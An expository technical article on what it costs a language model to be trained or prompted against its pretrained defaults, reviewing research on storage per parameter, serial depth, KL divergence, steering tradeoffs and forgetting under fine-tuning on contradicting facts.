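# What it costs a language model to behave against its pretrained defaults

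## What it means for a trained behaviour to cost a model something

Developers usually build a large language model, a neural network that continues text, in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text from a very large body of examples. In post-training, developers adjust it to answer questions, follow instructions and keep to a certain manner. Pretraining makes the model strongly favour some continuations over others. After the words "The capital of France is", a pretrained model gives nearly all its probability to "Paris", because the text it learned from nearly always continues that way. The *pretrained prior*, or default, is the full set of these probabilities before any later training or instruction.

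Sometimes people want a different output. A developer may train the model to answer "Rome", or a user may write in the prompt that the capital of France is Rome in a particular story. If the model then outputs "Rome", that is an *override*, a trained or prompted behaviour that replaces an output the prior favours. This example has little practical use, but updating a fact that has changed since pretraining has the same structure, and so does making a model refuse a request it would otherwise go along with. It is unclear whether an override uses up something needed for other tasks, so that a model made to output "Rome" would, for example, get worse at arithmetic.

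Language models have more difficulty producing outputs that are improbable under their pretrained prior, even when probability should not matter. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a coded message has one correct decoding, however odd the message. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, decoded 51% of messages in a simple cipher when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable run of words. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) found the same pattern when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 turned Pig Latin back into English. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated the tests on o1, an OpenAI model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least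 probable answers to 92% for the most probable. All these models are old now, and newer ones would probably score differently. The experiments measure only how hard the improbable output is to produce, not whether a model that produces it does worse at anything else.

### How a model arrives at a token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce each token, it runs the text so far through a stack of layers in a fixed order. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a part that processes each position separately. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the connection between layers as a *residual stream*, a long vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds its result to. After the last layer, the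 network turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Each run through the stack is called a forward pass.

Language models routinely change their leading candidate for the next token between early and late layers. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used a probe that translates the state after each layer into a prediction, and applied it to four open models of up to 8 billion parameters. In Pythia-6.9B, the top guess after the first layer was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, and later layers changed about 80% of those guesses. These early guesses reflect little more than word frequency, though, and it may take more to displace an answer like "Paris" once the layers that store facts have supplied it.

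Developers install overrides by changing the network's weights, the numbers that pretraining set. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model example answers and adjusts the weights to make each next token of those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes similar answers more or less likely depending on their scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) separates scores that stand for human preferences from scores that a program can verify, as with a mathematical result. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the resources needed for training by freezing a weight matrix W and learning only a small addition BA, where B and A are thin matrices with few entries. The network then computes with W + BA, and removing BA restores the original model exactly. Developers can also use a prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged.

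### The same arithmetic for Paris and for Rome

If the retrained model is a standard dense transformer, meaning that every token uses all the weights, giving the false answer takes no more computation than giving the true one. The network multiplies the same matrices in the same order whichever city it outputs. *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that transformers use the same amount of compute on every token of a forward pass, and treats this as waste to be reduced. Attention takes somewhat more compute as the text grows, but the increase depends on the text's length, not its content. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks, also keep the total constant, though different tokens use different weights.

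A model's compute per token is fixed, so overriding a pretrained default cannot increase it. The override can instead leave less of that compute for other work or make the output longer, and the training that installs it can damage weights that served another purpose.

A few designs are exceptions to the rule that every token gets the same amount of computation. In the mixture-of-depths models that Raposo and colleagues built, a router at certain blocks of layers admits a set number of tokens and lets the rest skip the block. In their best version, every second block processed only 12.5% of tokens. The total computation is still fixed, but tokens compete for it, so an override could in principle take some from neighbouring tokens. In "early exit" models, a token skips the remaining layers once the network has settled on its prediction, so an override that delays settling would require more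 computation. Other models run the same layers repeatedly. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) notes that some reporting suggests GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, loops in this way, while OpenAI's chief scientist puts the depth of its computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Looping would be an exception to the rule only if the number of loops varied from token to token.

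### Damage, cost and the resources at stake

*Training-time damage* is the loss of other abilities that comes from the weight changes themselves. *Inference-time cost* is the loss that arises while the model runs, because producing the behaviour competes with the task. The two call for different measurements. Take arithmetic problems, and let A₀ be the original model's accuracy on them. Let A_off be the accuracy of the retrained model on the same problems when nothing in the prompt calls for the override, and A_on its accuracy when the problem is set in the capital of France and the answer has to name the city. Then

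A₀ − A_off = training-time damage

A_off − A_on = inference-time cost

and the two sum to the whole loss, A₀ − A_on. If the override comes from a prompt, A_off equals A₀ and any loss is an inference-time cost. With LoRA, the experimenter has to measure A_off with the addition still in place, since taking it out restores the original model and hides the damage. The scoring must also leave the override itself out of account: a geography test that marks "Rome" wrong has found the behaviour that the developer asked for.

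Four resources could run short. Two of them, parameters and room in the residual stream, make up *representational capacity*, which is how much a network can store in its weights and keep distinct in its activations (the values it computes as it runs). According to Elhage and colleagues, the stream is the tighter of the two. A single layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by halfway through a 50-layer model, the stream has received output from 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions. What one layer writes stays until another deletes it, and the researchers saw hints that some components do little except clear space. A network that writes "Paris" and then has to cancel it and write "Rome" uses some of this room, but one city takes up little of a stream that, in a large model, can have tens of thousands of dimensions.

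The layers matter because they set *serial depth*, the number of computing steps that must happen one after another. A wider network can do more at once, but each step must still wait for the steps it depends on. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count the longest chain of elementary operations, such as additions or multiplications, that a model can perform between one written token and the next. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, their upper bounds rise from 4,490 operations at 1 billion parameters to 11,662 at 27 billion, an increase of about 2.6 times for 27 times the parameters.

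Sheffield and colleagues, who define the elementary operation a little differently, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with L layers, a residual stream of d dimensions and a text of S tokens:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. With 32 layers, 4,096 dimensions and 131,072 tokens, the depth is 32 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 2,624. Doubling the layers doubles the depth, while doubling the dimensions adds only 128 steps, about 5%. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth has grown slowly across open models in recent years, so larger models have gained storage much faster than they have gained consecutive steps.

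Output tokens are the remaining resource, and they make up for a lack of layers. Each token the model writes is fed back into the first layer, so a model that reasons in writing can take far more consecutive steps than one forward pass allows. Writing these extra tokens takes time and money, and sometimes their number is limited.

### What each kind of shortage would look like

If overrides do harm because capacity is limited, they should hurt small models most, especially on tasks that already strain them. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, show how such a shortage might work, although they studied the order of training data rather than overrides. They trained small image classifiers first on images with random labels and then on the correct task. Narrow networks ended up worse at the task than networks of the same size trained on it from the start,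 while wide networks were barely affected. The narrow networks also reused more of the units they had used for the early data. In language models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters, spending the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish left the model worse at English afterwards, at every size. Harwani and Zheng had increased the amount of data along with model size, so even the largest model had little spare capacity. Whether a model counts as small therefore depends on how much it has already learned.

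The image experiments also complicate the prediction. The narrow networks had enough capacity to learn the correct task, and they did learn it when they were trained on it first. Their training history held them back. A finding that overrides hurt small models most would therefore be equally consistent with a lack of storage and with a network that has become too rigid to rearrange what it stores.

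A shortage of layers should show up in problems that the model must solve in several steps without writing any of them down. For example, a model trained to treat Rome as the capital of France might be asked which river runs through the French capital. To answer consistently, it has to get to Rome first and then to the Tiber, and if replacing Paris takes extra layers, too few may remain for the river. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) found something like this with no override involved. The researchers gave six open models questions of the form "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and picked out cases where the model knew both facts separately but failed on the combination. The models tended to identify the performer, John Lennon, in early layers and the spouse in later ones. The researchers then copied a state from a later layer back into an earlier one, which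 in effect gave the model more layers. For up to 66% of the failures, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. Because that figure assumes the best choice for each question, it shows what is possible rather than how often the method would fix a failure in practice. In four of the six models, the first step also finished later, on average, in the failed cases than in the successful ones; in the other two it finished slightly earlier.

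Other work weakens the late-layer explanation. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether the steps occupy successive bands of layers, and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier studies in which the model retrieved the intermediate answer correctly but the higher layers often failed to use it. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports a result that further complicates tests of overrides. Four models, including GPT-4o, were fine-tuned on invented facts. They recalled each fact perfectly and could combine two of them in written reasoning, but did no better than chance at combining them without it. The invented facts contradicted nothing, so a model that has learned "Rome" by fine-tuning and cannot get to the Tiber may be showing only that recently learned facts combine badly. An experiment needs new, uncontroversial facts alongside the false ones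 to tell whether the contradiction is the cause.

If overriding a default takes extra output tokens, answers should get longer, though accuracy may not change. McCoy and colleagues saw this in o1, which formed acronyms from the first letters of words (a common task) with 100% accuracy and from the second letters (a rare one) with 99.9%, but used far more tokens on the rare version. Limiting the length of answers should then lower accuracy, and lifting the limit should restore it.

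Forgetting differs from all of these because it damages the weights, so its effects should persist when the override is not in use. The model retrained on Rome should do worse on questions unrelated to France, however much room it has to reason. If the drop in performance vanishes as soon as the prompt stops calling for the behaviour, forgetting is not the cause.

### Facts, styles, dispositions and plain extra work

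Replacing Paris with Rome is a convenient example because the override changes one word, although that word is tied to many others (the Eiffel Tower, the Seine). Much of what post-training changes is more diffuse. Lambert gives two models the same opening, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained-only model, answers George W. Bush and then continues with fragments of web text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives the name and the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models give the same fact in different styles. Style affects nearly every token of an answer, so even a slight cost per token could do harm at many points. Some styles also use more tokens. Lambert contrasts a one-sentence reply about sleeping better with a formatted plan many times as long.

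A disposition is a tendency in what the model does, such as refusing dangerous requests or admitting doubt. It should usually operate only in some situations, so the network also has to work out whether it applies before answering. Results about factual knowledge, such as the capitals of countries, may therefore not apply to refusals, or the reverse. The effect also depends on how far the behaviour departs from the pretrained default, which researchers often measure with KL divergence, a number for how much one probability distribution differs from another.

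Many instructions don't conflict with a model's pretrained defaults. If the question is about the capital of France, a model may give a one-word answer even without being told to. But each instruction still adds text to process and a condition to meet, and these demands add up. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) estimates that a table of text-replacement rules can have about 44 lines, give or take 7, before the accumulated load exhausts a model's reserve, for a performance level of 0.5. This estimate applies to the start of an answer on a short text with few replacements; longer texts and denser replacements draw on the same reserve. Replacing words can also make a text improbable, so the figure probably reflects both load and conflict with the model's defaults. An experimenter who adds an instruction and sees accuracy fall can separate these two effects only by also testing an instruction of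 similar length that matches what the model would have done anyway.

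## What theory predicts about storage, depth and distance from the prior

Simple calculations show roughly how much storage, retraining and depth an override should need, but they rest on assumptions that real models only partly meet.

### Bits per parameter

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so choosing one answer out of 10,000 takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated how many bits a transformer can store by training models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of up to 10 million invented people, with random birth dates, universities and employers. Models trained on each fact about 1,000 times stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width. Models trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter.

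Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on sequences of random tokens. These sequences have no pattern to learn, so a model can only get better at predicting them by storing them. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This is a lower bound on capacity, since training may not find the weights that store the most. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same method to another family of small transformers and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. The figure depends on the set-up, and all these models are far smaller than commercial ones.

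Suppose a developer wants a model to give new answers to 1,000 questions, and each answer is one of 10,000 equally likely alternatives. Then

1,000 × log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13,300 bits

13,300 bits ÷ 2 bits per parameter ≈ 6,600 parameters

A model with 7 billion parameters would need about 7,000 of them, or one millionth, to store new answers to a thousand facts. At 0.78 bits per parameter, it would need 17,000. If overriding that many facts damages the model, lack of room for the new answers is an unlikely reason.

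The calculation covers only the answers, but the model also has to recognise when an exception applies. Allen-Zhu and Li's formula includes a term for this, because their models had to learn which names occurred as well as the facts about them. Picking out N names from N₀ possible ones takes about N × log₂(N₀/N) bits. If the 1,000 questions are scattered among a million that the model might be asked, this term adds about 10,000 bits and brings the total to about 11,600 parameters.

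That is still very little, but the formula treats each question as a fixed name. Users phrase a question in many ways, ask it in other languages, or mention France only indirectly. If an override holds only inside a story, the model must also work out whether it is inside the story, and a count of stored bits does not measure that computation. For a disposition such as refusing dangerous requests, the answer takes almost no storage, and nearly all the difficulty is in recognising the requests.

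The calculation also assumes that the model has spare capacity. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise individual examples until their capacity is full and only then begin to rely on general patterns. A model that is already full has to lose something to store exceptions. Replacing "Paris" with "Rome" outright might need no extra capacity, but keeping both and using each in the right place would need some. Ordinary fine-tuning also adjusts weights that other abilities share, rather than setting aside 6,600 parameters for the new answers, so the damage could be much larger than the amount of information stored would suggest.

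LoRA keeps the new weights separate, which makes their storage capacity easier to measure. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) repeated the random-token experiment with LoRA adapters on frozen models and found that they stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. A typical adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold about 80 million bits, enough for some 6 million exceptions of 13.3 bits each.

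The same experiments give a rough measure of how much storage capacity it takes to contradict a pretrained default. Each random sequence contained 704 bits, which is what a model that gave every token equal probability would need to encode it. A small model pretrained on Wikipedia text needed 1,165 bits, because it gave high probability to tokens that did not appear. The LoRA addition had to remove this 461-bit excess before Tan and colleagues counted anything as stored. They then attached the same additions to a randomly initialised network, which had not learned to favour any tokens, and let training adjust the overall scale of its outputs. In four of five configurations, the additions stored only 2 to 7% more per parameter than on the pretrained network. In the fifth, which changed only the attention layers, they stored 31% more.

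Tan and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the need to override confident predictions. The evidence is weak, because the two networks also differ in other ways and each has only 2.2 million parameters. It suggests that working against a prior uses a small amount of storage.

### How far the probabilities have to move

The excess of 461 bits reflects how improbable the pretrained model found the new text. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) applies the same idea to a whole distribution of outputs. If the original model gives an output y the probability π₀(y) and the retrained model gives it π(y), then

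KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) × ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

where the sum runs over all outputs. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

Suppose training raises the probability of some behaviour from p to q and leaves the relative probabilities of everything else unchanged. The formula then reduces to

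KL = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Raising a behaviour's probability from 0.001 to 0.99 gives a KL divergence of about 6.8 nats, compared with about 1.1 nats for raising it from 0.3 to 0.99. By this measure, installing a behaviour that the pretrained model almost never shows is about six times as large a change as strengthening one it shows fairly often.

Developers often use KL to restrain reinforcement learning. As Lambert explains, the reward is at best a stand-in for what people want, and a model can over-optimise it. Training therefore maximises the average reward minus a penalty β × KL(π ‖ π₀), where a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. The best possible distribution under this rule is

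π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward for output y, and Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π\* into the quantity that training maximises:

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀) = β × ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π\*, so no other distribution does as well as π\*.

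If the desired behaviour receives a reward r and everything else receives zero, the odds of the desired behaviour grow by a factor of exp(r/β). Raising its probability from 0.001 to 0.99 multiplies the odds by about 99,000, which requires r to be 11.5 times β. Starting from 0.3, the odds have to grow only 231 times, which requires r to be 5.4 times β.

The formula also implies that an override need not harm anything else. Two outputs with the same reward keep the same relative probabilities. On a prompt where every output earns the same reward, the model should not change, so changing its answer about the capital of France should leave its arithmetic alone. Any damage from training is therefore a departure from the ideal solution. Such departures are expected because the formula assumes training can set each prompt's probabilities independently, but a real network produces them all from the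 same weights. Training also applies the penalty only to the prompts it uses, so the penalty does not cover arithmetic unless those prompts include some.

Another assumption is that training reaches the optimum, which can fail when the prior is very low. Tan and colleagues hid two-digit codes in their training data and compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several of the model's own answers to each prompt. Fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the codes and GRPO stored none. During GRPO, the model made 1,536 attempts at each code that appeared 64 times in the data and got it right between 0 and 10 times, so it was rarely rewarded. A behaviour with a prior probability of 0.001 would have a similar problem, since it would appear about once in a thousand attempts.

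KL measures how much a model's output changes, and we can infer very little from it about the computation behind the change. If a model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.001 in answer to every question, adding 11.5 to that token's score just before the scores are converted into probabilities would raise it to 0.99. The KL would be 6.8 nats on every question, though the change requires only one number and no reasoning. By contrast, a model that guesses at random whether a 200-digit number is prime would have to learn a difficult calculation to always be right, but the KL would be only ln 2, or about 0.7 nats per question.

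Length also matters, because the KL of an answer adds up over its tokens. A change of style that averages 0.05 nats per token comes to 25 nats over 500 tokens, far more than the 6.8 nats for replacing a single fact. Anyone comparing facts with styles therefore has to specify whether they measure KL per token or per answer. Experiments have linked KL to how much a model forgets, but the definition of KL doesn't imply this link.

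### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Complexity theory describes the limits of a forward pass by how many consecutive steps a problem needs as its input grows. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve when the number of components grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The components can do simple counting, such as checking whether more than half of their inputs are 1. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that write no intermediate text inside this class.

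Many mathematicians believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems with fast step-by-step solutions lie outside TC⁰. One example, from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, is planning a series of actions whose results depend partly on chance. If widely believed conjectures hold, even circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length cannot solve this planning problem.

Written reasoning can raise these limits. For an input of length n, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* gives the following results, some of which use simplified forms of attention.

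| Tokens of written reasoning | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Everything solvable in linear time, and nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
| Up to a power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) attributes the polynomial-time result to Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). It also describes a related result by Li and colleagues that a transformer with a constant number of layers can use written reasoning to solve serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

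These theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, so we can't tell from them whether one override leaves a real model too few layers for a task. A real model has a fixed number of layers, and an override probably adds a fixed number of steps. Suppose that correcting "Paris" to "Rome" takes 3 of a model's 32 layers. The model stays in the same complexity class, but it has 29 layers left for what follows, which is 9% fewer. A task that needs 20 layers would be unaffected, and one that needs 31 would fail. Overrides should therefore cause failures only in problems that already use nearly all the layers, and the failures should appear suddenly as problems reach that depth. If an override causes such a failure, writing down "Rome" first should fix it, since the model can then read the corrected answer at the first layer.

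The override might also take no extra layers. Training could make the network retrieve "Rome" where it used to retrieve "Paris", and later layers would then work as before. Only a network that retrieves "Paris" first and then corrects it would need extra layers. Either way, the total depth available stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues define their depth measure so that prompting, reinforcement learning and distillation (training on another model's outputs) do not change it.

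Storage can make up for a lack of depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a shallow circuit can reproduce any function with a large enough lookup table, and their definition excludes such tables by limiting the circuit's size. A model could likewise store "Tiber" directly as the river in the French capital instead of working it out from "Rome". If each of the thousand exceptions had 20 such consequences, storing them all would take another 266,000 bits, or about 133,000 parameters at 2 bits each. A large model has room for that, but the training data would have to include the consequences, and nobody can list them all in advance.

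The theorems also only prove that suitable weights exist. Training may not find them, so a model can fail at a task that its architecture allows.

### Interference between directions

Even with spare parameters and layers, an override could disturb other information in the residual stream. A stream with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes small networks that represent more features (properties of the input, such as whether it mentions France) than they have dimensions. They do this through *superposition*, in which the features' directions partly overlap.

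In some of the toy networks, five features shared a plane and pointed to the corners of a pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. Adding one unit along a feature's direction raises the reading for each of its two neighbours by 0.31 and lowers the reading for the other two by 0.81. A network can filter out some of these unwanted changes, for example by setting negative values to zero. Overlaps can also be much smaller in more dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.016, though an override might overlap with thousands of directions at once. The researchers call it "very unclear" what carries over from these toy models to real networks.

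Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, worked out what such interference could do to a model's answers. *Steering* adds a fixed vector to the network's internal states while it runs, in order to strengthen a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. Let r be the size of the vector. Wolf and colleagues score the behaviour as the probability of a desired answer minus the probability of an undesired one, so the score B lies between −1 and 1. Their first theorem gives a lower bound:

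B(r) ≥ tanh(c × r + arctanh(B₀))

B₀ is the score without steering, and c depends on how well the vector separates desired from undesired answers. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. It is nearly straight in the middle, so the benefit grows in proportion to r there.

The second theorem concerns unrelated questions. It puts an upper bound on the probability P of a correct answer, which was P₀ before steering. Leaving out a small correction, the bound is

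P(r) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) × α × (1 + k × r²))

where α is a number between 0 and 1, and k depends on how much noise the vector adds. For small vectors, the bound falls with the square of r.

The square comes from assuming that steering affects the answers to an unrelated question at random. Suppose it multiplies the odds of half the wrong answers, relative to the right one, by eˣ and divides the odds of the other half by the same factor, with x proportional to r. The gains and losses nearly cancel, but multiplying adds slightly more than dividing takes away. On average, the weight of the wrong answers grows by a factor of (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2, which is about 1 + x²/2 when x is small.

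Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.8 and shows a desired behaviour with probability 0.5. If steering also multiplies the odds of the desired behaviour by eˣ, then at x = 0.1 the probability of that behaviour rises to 0.525, while the probability of a correct answer falls only to 0.799. At x = 1, the probabilities are 0.731 and 0.722. Making the vector ten times as large increases the benefit about ninefold and the harm nearly a hundredfold, which suggests steering lightly.

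Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, and on its chat version. They steered the pretrained model towards refusing harmful requests and rejecting racist statements, and steered the chat version in the opposite direction. A vector of size 2.5 was enough to turn the behaviour score from negative to positive. As the vector's size r grew, accuracy on questions about law, genetics and computer science followed a roughly parabolic curve, as did performance on programming problems. The results also fit the assumption of random noise fairly well. Among the ten most probable answer tokens, steering raised some and lowered others by amounts that were close to normally distributed, with a spread that grew in proportion to r.

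The measurements support quadratic harm better than the theorem does, because the theorem's upper bound is loose. Wolf and colleagues found α to be 0.5 or less. If α is 0.5, the bound starts above the model's real accuracy when there is no steering, and stays above it until k × r² reaches 1. With a noise level in the middle of the range they fitted to their data, this happens at r ≈ 2.8, slightly beyond the steering size that had reversed the behaviour. The theorem is therefore compatible with useful steering that does no harm. It also holds only with a certain probability, about 80% if ten tokens account for most of the answer.

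The theory does predict more harm from resisting a stronger default when combined with the earlier calculation about odds. Raising a behaviour's probability from 0.001 to 0.99 takes a log-odds shift of 11.5, while raising it from 0.3 to 0.99 takes 5.4. If the shift is proportional to the vector's length, the first vector has to be about 2.1 times as long and should do about 4.5 times as much harm. Vectors this long may be too large for the quadratic approximation, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

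It is less certain whether trained overrides interfere in the same way. Wolf and colleagues note that a step of preference training resembles steering with a very small vector, but that the many small steps of fine-tuning need not add random noise to other abilities. Fine-tuning can also include examples of other tasks, so that training corrects changes that harm them. A steering vector made only from examples of the desired and undesired behaviour is not corrected in this way.

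## Fine-tuning on contradicting facts and the damage to other knowledge

Fine-tuned models often forget facts unrelated to their new training data, even though the new answers should need very little of a large model's storage. All the losses described in this section occur during training.

### Contradicting a thousand facts

Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, compared what models forget when they learn new facts with what they forget when they learn contradictions. They call training on a contradiction a *dissonant update*. Most of their experiments used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, and they repeated some on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) and GPT-J (6 billion). The facts were short statements such as "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is French".

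The model first learned 2,000 facts through fine-tuning, and these stood for its old knowledge. After training on 1,000 new facts that contradicted nothing, it still recalled about 93% of the old ones. It kept more than 98% when most of the network was frozen and training changed only up to 20,000 neurons that earlier training had barely affected.

For the dissonant updates, the researchers started from a model that had learned both the 2,000 old facts and the 1,000 newer ones, then trained it to contradict 10, 100 or all of the newer ones. GPT-2 small also forgot many of the old facts, even though the contradictions had no connection with them.

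| Contradictions | What training could change | Old facts recalled | Contradictions learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | All weights | 11% | 100% |
| 10 | 8,000 most responsive neurons | 60% | 99% |
| 10 | 20,000 little-used neurons | 74% | 75% |
| 100 | All weights | 24% | 100% |
| 100 | 8,000 most responsive neurons | 54% | 97% |
| 100 | 20,000 little-used neurons | 32% | 59% |
| 1,000 | All weights | 18% | 99% |
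| 1,000 | 8,000 most responsive neurons | 20% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 20,000 little-used neurons | 8% | 100% |

Clemente and colleagues summarize the damage as a fall in accuracy to below 60% with only 10 to 100 contradictions. That matches the results for updating the most responsive neurons, which are those that training on the contradictions would change most. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights did far more harm, and updating little-used neurons no longer protected the old facts.

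Lack of storage probably doesn't explain the forgetting, because the model forgot old facts even when it learned almost none of the contradictions. When it was trained on 100 contradictions and could change only 8,000 little-used neurons, it learned 6% of the contradictions and recalled 43% of the old facts. GPT-2 XL showed the same pattern. ROME and MEMIT, which calculate a targeted weight change for each fact, also lost old facts. Given 1,000 contradictions, ROME installed 16% of them and kept 15% of the old facts, while MEMIT installed 20% and kept 61%.

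The experiment does not directly test overriding pretrained defaults, because fine-tuning had only just taught the model the facts that it then had to contradict. The 2,000 old facts also came from fine-tuning, and a fact that a model has seen in one sentence may be easier to lose than one that appeared in thousands of different texts during pretraining. The models are also old and small, so it is unclear how much of the result applies to current ones.

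The comparison is also uneven because the model that learned contradictions had already been trained on new facts, so it had one more round of training than the model it was compared with. Full fine-tuning also needed twice as many epochs, or passes through the data, to learn contradictions as to learn new facts. Clemente and colleagues report no control in which the extra round contained more non-conflicting facts. Even so, more training probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If another round of non-conflicting facts did as much damage as the one before it, the model would still recall about 86% of the old facts. In experiments with LoRA, Clemente and colleagues also used the same training settings for new facts and contradictions, and the contradictions still did much more damage.

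Oddly, 10 contradictions did at least as much harm as 1,000 when all the weights could change. The model may have learned a general habit of giving an answer other than the one it had been taught. A few examples might be enough to teach that habit, which would lower accuracy on every fact in the same format without erasing any of them. Accuracy on the old facts can't distinguish this from forgetting, but researchers could look at which wrong answers the model gives or ask about the same facts in a different way.

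### Conflicts within ordinary training data

A model's output probabilities can reveal that a statement contradicts what the model has learned, even before any training on that statement. Clemente and colleagues trained a simple classifier on these probabilities to distinguish familiar, new and contradicting statements, and it was right 98% of the time for a pretrained GPT-2. But the new statements were about invented people and places, so the classifier may have partly relied on their strange names.

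Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, used output probabilities to look for conflicts in ordinary training data. They described each token in the data by two numbers. One is the probability p that the model gives to the token. The other is the entropy of the model's prediction at that point,

H = −Σ P(v) × ln P(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is low when the model gives nearly all the probability to one token and high when it spreads it over many.

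A token with low p and low H is a *confident conflict*, meaning that the model gives most of its probability to a different token from the one in the training data. In Diao and colleagues' plots, the tokens of answers that a model had written itself had either a high probability or a high entropy. Mathematical solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-235B, also contained a cluster of confident conflicts, many of which were names such as "Jayden", rare technical terms or noise. So a confident conflict need not involve a false claim, and many are closer to a change of wording than of fact.

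The researchers then tested whether these tokens cause forgetting. They fine-tuned a model on the solutions but ignored the error on any token in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy. This nearly eliminated the loss of general ability. But ignoring tokens can also prevent useful learning. When they ignored the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, whatever their probability, the model's average mathematics score fell from 68.3 before fine-tuning to 65.6 after it.

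Their proposed method, entropy-adaptive fine-tuning, keeps every token but gives the confident ones less weight:

loss = −Σ (Hₜ / ln 20) × ln pₜ

The sum runs over the tokens t of the training answer, and the method calculates Hₜ from the model's 20 most probable tokens. The weight Hₜ / ln 20 is 1 when all 20 are equally likely and approaches 0 as the probability of one token approaches 1. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the same formula with every weight set to 1.

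The researchers trained three open models on 19,000 solutions. The general score below averages tests of academic knowledge, instruction following and Chinese pronoun resolution.

| Model | General: before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Entropy-weighted | Maths: before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Entropy-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 81.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 68.3 | 69.4 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 84.8 | 81.6 | 83.7 | 43.8 | 66.5 | 65.5 |
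| GLM4-9B | 76.6 | 70.6 | 72.7 | 34.5 | 40.1 | 39.4 |

The method avoided 78% of the general loss in Qwen3-4B, 66% in Qwen2.5-32B and only 35% in GLM4-9B. Much of the forgetting in GLM4-9B may therefore come from something other than confident conflicts, or the weighting may not suppress those conflicts enough. The Qwen3-4B result depends heavily on the Chinese pronoun test. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered that score from 85.2 to 74.5 and the other two by 1.5 points or less. In Qwen2.5-32B, the pronoun score rose and the damage was mainly to academic knowledge, where the score fell from 84.1 to 76.9.

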